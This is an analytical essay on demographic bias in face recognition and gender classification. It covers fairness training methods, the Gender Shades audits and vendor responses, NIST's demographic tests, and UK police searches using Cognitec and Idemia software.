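MixFairFace, DeSCon-All and DeSCon-WG all have a higher Gini coefficient of FMR than ArcFace with 50 layers, but a lower one with 100 layers, on both RFW and BFW. Perhaps these methods only help deeper networks. A simpler explanation is that chance in training gave the 50-layer ArcFace network an unusually low coefficient and the 100-layer one an unusually high one, which would affect every comparison with them. Training ArcFace five times at each depth could settle this. Testing on more faces can't, because the networks would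 be the same.

### General benchmarks and MixFairFace's fall

To check recognition in general, Linghu and colleagues also tested the networks on IJB-C. These are the true match rates at an FMR of 0.00001:

| Method | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 90.88% | 91.68% |
| DeFT | 90.53% | 91.32% |
| RamFace | 91.14% | 90.65% |
| MixFairFace | 73.44% | 80.63% |
| DeSCon-All | 90.93% | 91.95% |
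| DeSCon-WG | 91.54% | 92.16% |
| DeSCon-Hard | 91.43% | 91.90% |

With 50 layers, MixFairFace missed 27% of mated pairs, almost three times as many as ArcFace. A buyer who looked only at RFW would have ranked it among the best methods in the comparison. Five easier benchmarks would not have revealed the problem either, because the 50-layer network's accuracy on them was never more than 0.6 points below ArcFace's.

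This result matches the original paper only loosely, although Linghu and colleagues consider the two consistent. *MixFairFace* reports a low average TMR on IJB-C, 69.5%, but its CosFace baseline reached only 71.9%, so the loss was 2.4 points, compared with 17.4 in the re-run. The original experiment used a larger training set and a different selection of IJB-C images, and either could have affected the result. The re-run shows that MixFairFace can fail badly, for reasons that remain unknown, so a buyer should test for this.

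### Gains that vanish on new people

A fairness gain can hold on new photographs of the people used in training but disappear on people the network has not been trained on. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained recognition networks on CelebA photographs of 9,177 people, then tested them on other photographs of the same people and on photographs of 1,000 new people. They measured accuracy as the share of photographs whose closest match showed the right person.

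One remedy they tried was a larger CosFace margin for women, 0.75 instead of 0.35, with the men's margin unchanged. These are the results for a 152-layer network:

| Test and margin | Men | Women | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, equal margins | 89.0% | 82.7% | 6.3 |
| Same people, larger margin for women | 87.5% | 86.1% | 1.4 |
| New people, equal margins | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 |
| New people, larger margin for women | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 |

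The larger margin nearly closed the gap for people in the training set but almost doubled it for everyone else. The network had learned to separate the women in its training set, but not women in general. The angle between a woman's average embedding and the nearest other person's grew from 68.3 to 71.2 degrees for women in the training set, but shrank from 69.1 to 67.0 degrees for new women.

Penalizing the difference between men's and women's losses did less harm but helped very little. With an 18-layer network, the penalty turned a 3.0-point gap on the training images into a 0.5-point lead for women, but it only reduced the gap on new people from 4.6 points to 4.3.

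Applying the penalty to images held back from the main training task did not solve the problem. Cherepanova and colleagues write that fairness on new people got worse in every case. But in their figures, the smallest penalty narrowed the gap from 4.8 points to 4.3, while the next smallest widened it to 6.0.

Deliberately mislabelling some of the men's training photographs worked better. The team gave 30% of them the name of another man, chosen at random. With the 152-layer network, men's accuracy on new people stayed at 94.9% and women's rose from 90.7% to 91.8%. Random mislabelling is therefore a useful extra baseline, since a fairness method that can't beat it has little value.

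Fixing one gap can also widen another. On BUPT-Balancedface, the network with the larger margin for women was less accurate for all four racial groups, and the gap between Indian and Asian faces grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points.

The experiment by Cherepanova's team is good evidence against choosing a margin from results on the people in the training set, but weaker evidence against group margins in general. The team reports only one setting, with a margin more than twice the usual size, on a fairly small training set. Wang and Deng, who learned their margins and trained on far more people, did narrow the accuracy gaps on RFW.

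Another response is to limit how much the fairness term can overfit. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) accepts that this overfitting occurs and proposes applying fairness constraints only while fine-tuning the last layer. This suits attribute classifiers but doesn't carry over directly to recognition systems, which discard the last layer after training.

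### Levelling down

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why penalties on training data do so little. They split a group's expected error into label noise N, bias B (how badly the model fits even with ideal training) and variance V (the extra error on new images). For groups 1 and 2, the expected gap is:

gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

A large network fits its training labels almost perfectly, so N and B are close to zero and the gap is about |V₁ − V₂|. That difference barely appears in the training images, so a penalty computed on them has almost nothing to correct.

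Yet many published methods do narrow gaps on new images. Zietlow's team suspected that these methods made the classifier worse, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. They tested this on 13 CelebA attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses, comparing each method with its own baseline. The figures are averages in per cent, before and after, for the genders with the higher and lower rates.

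| Method | Accuracy, higher | Accuracy, lower | True positive rate, higher | True positive rate, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty | 94.5 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 87.9 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 |
| Fair Mixup | 93.9 → 90.4 | 91.4 → 86.4 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 |
| GAN-generated pairs | 94.5 → 94.0 | 90.1 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 |
| Domain-independent training | 93.7 → 93.0 | 89.5 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 |
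| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 94.5 → 94.4 | 90.1 → 90.4 | 73.9 → 74.1 | 61.3 → 59.8 |

The gap penalty cut the difference in true positive rates from 12.5 points to 3.8, but the classifier also found fewer of the people with each attribute, whatever their gender. Fair Mixup's result was even worse. In most papers, the gap penalty's smaller difference would look like a success.

Adaptive g-SMOTE, the team's own method, creates new training images by blending the GAN codes of several faces that share an attribute. It makes more images of whichever gender the classifier currently handles worse. The method raised accuracy for the lower-scoring gender by 0.2 points. This gain is small and may partly reflect how the team selected its models, because it chose the best-scoring version of each one on the same images it used for the final figures. The method also widened the gap in true positive rates from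 12.5 points to 14.3.

Whether a method levels down depends partly on the measure. Domain-independent training lowered accuracy for both genders but raised the true positive rate for both, by nine points for the worse-served gender. Zietlow and colleagues prefer accuracy because a classifier can raise its true positive rate by labelling more faces as positive. Domain-independent training could still be the better choice where a missed positive does more harm than a false alarm.

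*FineFACE* (2024), which uses a classifier with fine-grained features, suggests that levelling down is avoidable. On the same 13 attributes as the earlier work, it reports that the true positive rate rose by about 14% for the worse-served group and 3% for the better-served one, and the gap between them fell to 1.2 points. Accuracy rose for the worse-served group and fell slightly for the other.

Another example comes from face recognition, where Cherepanova's team re-tested SensitiveNets, a method that removes gender information from embeddings. Applying its penalty to men's photographs cut the gap on new people from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. Applying it to women's photographs widened the gap to 8.4 points. *MixFairFace*'s results on IJB-C are a milder example. False matches fell by 36% for the darkest of six skin tones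 but more than doubled for the lightest, and the true match rate fell for all six.

Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable to narrow a gap by making results worse for the stronger group. Terhörst and colleagues accept it, since a method can only reduce a difference by improving the weak groups or adjusting the strong ones. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that harming one group without helping another can rarely be justified. They don't object to a loss for one group that makes another group's gain possible. Their argument is strongest where accuracy benefits the person concerned, as in cancer screening or unlocking a phone. It is weaker for a police search, where a missed match may do no harm to the person in the photograph.

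Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates for every group instead of equal rates. A border agency, for example, could require a TMR of at least 98% in every group at a fixed maximum FMR. A vendor could not meet that rule by making its best-served group worse off, but the rule would allow any gap between groups that are all above the minimum, so the agency might want to limit the gap as well.

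## Audits and re-audits of commercial gender classifiers

Outside researchers can't run most of these checks on a commercial product, because the vendor keeps its network and training data private. But they can test the product on a labelled set of photographs, publish the errors, and then test a new version on the same photographs. Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji did this with commercial gender classifiers.

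### The first audit

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) for *Gender Shades* (2018). Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience), so Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). It uses official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries with a high share of women in parliament.

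A dermatologist assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type from the portrait. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Fitzpatrick types guessed from photographs are imprecise, but an error of one type usually leaves a person in the same group.

These are the shares of faces that each product gave the wrong gender:

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
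| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people tested but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time for women with the darkest skin, type VI, which is close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

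Gender Shades seems to have swapped the labels "positive predictive value" and "true positive rate". It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of faces labelled "female" that belong to men. But its headline figures fit the ordinary error rate, which for women is the share labelled "male". If Face++ mislabelled 34.5% of the 271 darker-skinned women and 0.7% of the 318 darker-skinned men, its error rate for all darker-skinned people would be 16.2%, close to the 16.5% in the paper. Treating the row labelled "true positive rate" as correctly labelled gives 13.2%.

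Portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which might have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had the most consistent pose and lighting. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, much the same as in the full set. All of Microsoft's errors on these portraits were on darker-skinned women. This is good evidence against photo quality as the main cause, although only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women. It doesn't prove that skin tone itself causes the errors, because, as Buolamwini and Gebru suggest, darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

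### What the companies said they changed

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 without telling any of them who the other two were. They published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT that the new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. He said the work had taken eight or nine months and wasn't specifically a response to the paper. IBM also ran its own test on a similar set of faces. Quartz reported that the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%, which IBM described as a nearly tenfold improvement.

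Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test data, started new data collection focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It reported that error rates fell by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women overall. Megvii didn't reply to the researchers.

Neither company published its new training data, or the results of changing one thing at a time.

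### The re-audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018. They also added two companies, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. Where the table gives two figures, the first is from 2017 and the second from 2018.

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
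| Face++ | 10.0% → 1.6% | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.8% → 0.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% → 4.4% | 34.7% → 17.0% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Amazon | 8.7% (2018 only) | 31.4% (2018 only) | 0.0% (2018 only) |
| Kairos | 6.6% (2018 only) | 22.5% (2018 only) | 0.0% (2018 only) |

The gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men narrowed because results improved for the women and did not worsen for the men, so there is no sign of levelling down. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell about fourteenfold, which is compatible with its claim of a reduction of "up to 20 times" for darker-skinned people.

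IBM's claim held up less well in the re-audit, which found an error rate of 17.0% for darker-skinned women, nearly five times IBM's own figure. Raji and Buolamwini traced the discrepancy to confidence scores. IBM had counted only the answers in which its classifier was more than 99% confident, whereas they counted every answer.

Counting only high-confidence answers can make a classifier's error rate look much lower. If a classifier mislabels 46 of 271 women, its error rate is 17%. If it is more than 99% confident about only 200 of them, and wrong about 7 of those, its error rate on confident answers is 3.5%, and the other 39 mistakes are left out. The omissions would also be uneven across groups. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict cut-off would mostly have excluded darker-skinned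 women.

The re-audit had a similar but smaller omission, because it excluded any photograph in which the product found no face. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women, 1.52%, is consistent with four errors among 263 or 264 women, which would mean that the product missed the faces of seven or eight others. Counting those as failures would raise the rate to a little over 4%, still a large improvement on 20.8%. Audits like this should report missed faces separately. Buolamwini herself began the research after commercial programs failed to find a face in some of her own photographs.

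### Amazon's objections

In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, the head of AI at Amazon's cloud division, called the re-audit of Rekognition misleading. He made four main points.

His first argument was that nobody can judge police face recognition from an audit of gender labels. He was right, and Grother and colleagues at NIST made the same complaint. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini replied that companies need to check every system that analyses faces for harmful bias. She was also right, since Amazon was selling the gender labels too.

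Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. But the version was current when they tested it in August, so the later improvements do not make their result wrong.

His third objection was that the researchers hadn't stated a confidence threshold. Amazon recommends 99% for police work. A threshold would probably have lowered Rekognition's error rate, as it did IBM's, by leaving out the harder faces. But it only protects people if customers use it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, an Amazon customer, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

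Wood also reported that Amazon had run the newer version on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in gender-classification accuracy between ethnicities. With 1,000 people in a group, Amazon could hardly have missed a gap of 31 points. But the company gave no error rates, didn't sort people by skin tone and didn't release the photographs. Wood also cited a face recognition test in which Rekognition produced no false matches between parliamentary portraits and a million other images at the 99% threshold. He didn't say how many true matches it missed at that threshold, or for which people.

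Computerworld reported in *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* that about 45 AI researchers had signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

### New faces and new tasks

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) later tested commercial products on a different dataset, CelebSET, which consists of celebrity photographs. In gender classification, the accuracy gap between groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai, a company that neither earlier audit had covered.

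Amazon's results in August 2018 were much like those of the companies in the first audit in 2017. By the time of this test, after an audit had named Amazon too, its gap had almost disappeared. This gives some support both to Wood's claim about the newer version and to Raji and Buolamwini's view that naming companies gets them to act.

The products that had narrowed their gender-classification gaps still had large gaps on other tasks, such as estimating age, which the earlier audits had not tested. Either the companies had worked only on the task that had drawn criticism, or their changes for gender did not carry over to age. In both cases, a good result on an audited task is weak evidence about how the product performs on other tasks.

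*Saving Face* is mostly about the ethics of auditing, and warns that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect. For instance, building a representative test set requires collecting sensitive face data from the groups at risk. CelebSET results may also overstate how well a product works on strangers, because pictures of celebrities are very common in training data.

### Did retraining close the gap?

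The error rates certainly fell. It is harder to say why.

Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a control group in the re-audit because nobody had tested them on these portraits in 2017. If their error rates had also halved over the year, much of the progress at the other three companies could have come from general improvements in the technology rather than from the audit. The researchers also chose the two companies deliberately, Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades* and Amazon because it was promoting its product to police. A better experiment would test ten companies, publish the names of five chosen at random, and test all ten again.

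By IBM's account, the work began about nine months before February 2018, around May 2017, long before the researchers sent it the paper. IBM had an obvious interest in saying so, but its release came only 66 days after it received the paper, which is quick for a new dataset and a new network.

Even if the audit did cause the improvement, we can't tell how much of it came from better data, because IBM changed its network as well as its training images, and Microsoft changed its classifier as well as its dataset. Either company could easily have separated the two effects by training its old network on the new data and publishing the result. In the controlled face recognition experiments described earlier, equal numbers from each group did not by themselves close the racial gap, so the evidence does not establish the popular claim that the vendors "fixed it with diverse data".

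The companies may also have fitted their products to the benchmark. PPB had not been released at the time of the re-audit, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites, the paper explained how to rebuild the set, and IBM built a similar one. The earlier results for Multiaccuracy Boost on PPB suggest that even a little data of this kind can improve a classifier substantially. I don't think fitting to PPB explains all of the improvement, because Microsoft's gap was also tiny on CelebSET, which contains quite different photographs. It is much more plausible that the companies fitted their products to the task of gender classification than to these particular faces.

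### Withdrawn products and newer benchmarks

Some companies eventually removed the feature instead of improving it. In 2020 Google's image-labelling service replaced the tags "man" and "woman" with "person". That June, IBM left the face recognition market and shut down the service that the researchers had audited. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces that decision partly to *Gender Shades* and partly to the protests against racism that summer. Microsoft, which had the best results in the re-audit, announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender and age labels in its Face service, along with emotion recognition.

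Microsoft's decision suggests that accuracy was not the only problem. A classifier with two labels will misclassify some people, however good its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru noted in 2018 that these products ignored transgender identities, and that the companies didn't document whether the labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. Their own benchmark has the same weakness, because its gender labels relied on names, titles and appearance. Withdrawing the classifier removes the problem for that product, but it also prevents further audits, so nobody can check whether the 2018 gains lasted.

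The drive for diverse data also raised a problem of consent. After the first audit, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs people had uploaded to Flickr. They had shared the photographs under a Creative Commons licence but had not agreed to the use of their faces in this kind of research.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Nature* in 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants, obtained their consent and lets them withdraw their images. They also reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so auditors don't need to guess these from a face. Obtaining consent makes collecting images slow and expensive, and dividing 1,981 people by ancestry, age and pronouns together leaves small groups.

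FHIBE includes details such as hairstyle, lighting and camera settings, which help explain a gap as well as measure it. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Sony's researchers linked this to greater variety in hairstyles, which is consistent with the earlier work on hair and face recognition.

Researchers also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary words. When asked about people's occupations, the vision-language model BLIP-2 gave some answers that repeated stereotypes, and a few that described the person as a criminal or sex worker. Error rates for "male" and "female" would not capture this. A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels for an auditor to check, and anyone can ask it for a person's gender even if its developer has never sold a gender classifier.

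## Government tests of face recognition in use

A government laboratory can ask vendors for their algorithms and run them on millions of official photographs, whereas the auditors of gender classifiers had to collect their own portraits and send them to a vendor's public service. NIST does this in the United States, mostly with prototypes that developers submit. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the version of the software that police were using.

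### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government operations: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three kinds mostly met official standards for portraits. The border photographs did not, because officers had little time and little control over the surroundings. The team ran each algorithm as submitted, without retraining it, and did not try to explain the gaps. These were the main ones:

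| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Usual size of the gap | 10 to more than 100 times | Less than 3 times |
| Region of birth | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, lowest for East Europeans | In border photographs, higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians, raised for African Americans and Asians | Highest for Asians and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
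| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

The false positive gaps matter more, because they were much larger and appeared in most of the algorithms even with good photographs. False negatives varied more between algorithms, with overall rates from below 0.5% to above 10%. The high false negative rates for Asians and American Indians in mugshots may be unrelated to race. Grother and colleagues had not yet checked whether more time had passed between those people's photographs, and ageing is a major cause of missed matches.

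Several algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false match rates (FMR) for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for Caucasian ones. This fits the idea that training data causes much of the racial gap, although NIST knew only where the developers were based and didn't know which faces they had trained on.

The other exception is in one-to-many search. Most search algorithms had the same gaps as one-to-one algorithms, but NIST could not detect any false positive gap in the one from the French company Idemia. It also names NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks among the developers whose search algorithms did well in this respect. Unlike a one-to-one algorithm, a search algorithm can use the enrolled database. It could, for instance, compare a high score with the same photograph's scores against everyone else in the database, much like the cohort normalisation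 described earlier.

### Has higher accuracy brought smaller gaps?

Grother and colleagues expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps. For false negatives this is partly arithmetic, since an algorithm that misses 0.5% of mated pairs has little room for a gap of several points. The same reasoning doesn't apply to false positives, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall FMR and measures accuracy by how many mated pairs the algorithm then misses. A developer can improve its ranking without spreading false matches more evenly across groups. In 2019 NIST acknowledged that developers' main incentive in its tests was to reduce overall false negatives, and said it planned to report accuracy in a way that would encourage equal false positive rates.

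NIST's current one-to-one tables list the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates (FMRs) among demographic groups. Some of the underlying figures appear in slides that Patrick Grother presented in June 2026. With an Innovatrics algorithm and a threshold set for an overall FMR of 0.00003, pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, while pairs of Ghanaian men of that age did so once in 1,550, about 15 times as often.

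Adding women and other age groups makes the range much wider. For another algorithm in the slides, mt_003, the lowest rate across six countries was about 1 in 76,000, for men aged 20 to 35 from one country. The highest was roughly 500 times that, about 1 in 150, for women over 65 from another country.

An algorithm can have both a small demographic gap and high accuracy. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports a 2022 company announcement that Idemia's algorithm had the most even false match rates of the 100 most accurate in NIST's one-to-one test. The algorithm also ranked fourth for accuracy in three of the test's categories. The claim comes from the vendor but refers to figures NIST measured.

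The overall pattern has not changed much since then. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leaders in the ranking have changed but the demographic gaps remain. Higher accuracy has reduced missed matches, but it has not reliably evened out false matches across demographic groups.

Search algorithms differ just as widely. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples from a test with a database of about 350,000 people. With one algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

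Part of the factor of 200 comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore has 3.4 times as many chances to match a similar-looking stranger as a search for an East European woman. If false positives rise in proportion to those chances, the algorithm accounts for a factor of about 60. For West African women, NIST gives a factor of 19, but the database has only 10,675 of them, so the same correction raises the figure to about 50. A police force with a different mix of people in its database would get different ratios from the same software.

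For this reason, Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their own algorithm on their own images.

### Cognitec and the British police database

British police use face recognition software from the company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, they run around 25,000 searches a month, using images from sources such as CCTV, phones, doorbell cameras and social media.

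The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software on photographs of 401 volunteers: actors, extras and police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity. The database held about 180,000 custody images, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

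With no threshold, the right person ranked first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. For each of five thresholds, the table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for people in the database and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for people not in it.

| Threshold | TPIR, white | TPIR, Asian | TPIR, Black | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
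| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, the Black FPIR is about 140 times the white FPIR, but that ratio is unreliable. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as we would expect if only one of the 168 white volunteers had any false positives. The same problem affects the widely reported figure that Black women get false positives almost 100 times as often as white women. At 0.75, where there are more errors, the ratio between those two groups is 12. The gap itself is not in doubt, since chance alone would produce such a difference at 0.80 less than once in a thousand tests.

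The person at risk in these searches is usually someone in the database who resembles the person in the crime-scene picture. The laboratory estimated who would come up as the top false candidate if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of those candidates but only 1% of the people searched for. White men would be 29% of the candidates and 69% of the people searched for. The estimate probably exaggerates Black women's share of false candidates, because the test database contains equal numbers of each group and the real one has far fewer photographs of Black women.

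### Raising the threshold

The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, and police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to report that the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the next month.

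At 25,000 searches a month, the change would cut the number that return a candidate from 14,000 to 3,500. A candidate may be the wrong person, so this drop doesn't show how many criminals the police failed to identify. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the overall TPIR only from 99.0% to 91.9%, so most of the lost candidates would have been false if crime-scene pictures were as good as the test photographs. But crime-scene pictures are often much worse, which lowers the scores of true matches too, so the police probably also lost many real leads.

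The council could have settled this by sampling searches that returned a candidate only at the lower threshold and counting how many of those candidates investigators later confirmed. Without that count, neither the forces' complaint nor the view that they lost only false leads has much support.

A strict threshold also replaces a gap in false positives with a gap in missed matches. At a threshold of 0.90, nobody in the test got a false positive, but the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. A missed match rarely harms a suspect, but it could matter to victims, whose cases are less likely to be solved when the software misses the offender.

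At an intermediate setting of 0.85, FPIR for Black women was 1.2%, the software found about 97% of both white and Black people, and the laboratory found that the remaining false positive gaps were not statistically significant. This setting looks like the best compromise in the test, but it might not work as well in practice because the real database is about a hundred times as large. If the comparisons were independent, an overall FPIR of 0.2% would rise to about 19% in a database of that size.

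The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least a tenth of the test's searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else.

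The Home Office defends the lower setting by saying that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence. According to the police council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. The laboratory did not test the operators, and Grother and colleagues cite research in which people were often poor at such comparisons, with accuracy that varied by race and sex. Human review is a reasonable safeguard, but there is little evidence that it removes the bias.

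Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the journalists that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had no chance to comment at the time. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

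### Updating the software

In 2021 the Home Office upgraded the police database's search algorithm. When it tested the new algorithm the following year, it found seven times as many correct matches as before. However, the algorithm still produced more false positives for women than for men, and its results also differed between racial groups.

A second update was available when the laboratory ran its test. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's current version was 5.9, while the police still had 5.5. A Cognitec manager said that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias". This is plausible, but it is the vendor's own claim. The laboratory could check it by running version 5.9 on the same photographs of the 401 volunteers, which would also show how much of the gap the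 police could have closed without changing supplier.

In slides, Grother recommends regular updates and warns about old algorithms. In one example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. This is a good reason to update, but the example concerns missed matches, and the police system's main problem was false matches.

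### Replacing the algorithm

The Home Office chose Idemia to replace Cognitec through an open competition that considered accuracy in the department's own tests. Idemia was one of the developers whose search algorithms had no detectable false positive gap in 2019. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) then repeated the Cognitec test with the same 401 volunteers and a nearly identical database.

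Idemia's scores separated the two kinds of search completely. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of zero in every group. (Idemia and Cognitec use different scales, so their thresholds are not comparable.)

Perfect scores allow no comparison, but the laboratory also tested looser thresholds that produced errors. The table compares those results with Cognitec's at roughly similar overall error rates.

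| Software and threshold | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |

Idemia's FPIR for Black people is only about one and a half times its FPIR for white people, compared with ten times for Cognitec at a threshold of 0.75. This is the best evidence that the replacement is fairer as well as more accurate, and it agrees with NIST's findings for an earlier Idemia algorithm on different photographs. Even at a threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 5%, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, although people over 42 had significantly fewer false positives than younger people.

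The gap in missed matches between Asian and Black people was almost as wide with the newer Idemia software as with Cognitec. At a very strict threshold, Idemia found 90.0% of people overall, including 95.2% of Asian, 89.7% of white and 85.1% of Black volunteers. Cognitec's figures at 0.90 were 97.9%, 91.3% and 86.9%. The group missed most often changed from Black men to Black women. This hardly matters with good photographs, because Idemia doesn't need such a strict threshold for them. However, blurred or badly lit pictures produce lower scores, so the same gap could appear at an ordinary threshold.

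The test photographs were large and in focus, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart and every face fully in the frame. The results therefore provide little evidence about accuracy on lower-quality pictures. The laboratory notes that police images vary in quality and may need a different threshold.

The number of volunteers also limits what the test can show, since only 60 were Black women. If their roughly 590 searches were independent, zero false positives would rule out a true FPIR above about 0.5%. But each woman appears in several searches, and if her searches tended to succeed or fail together, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

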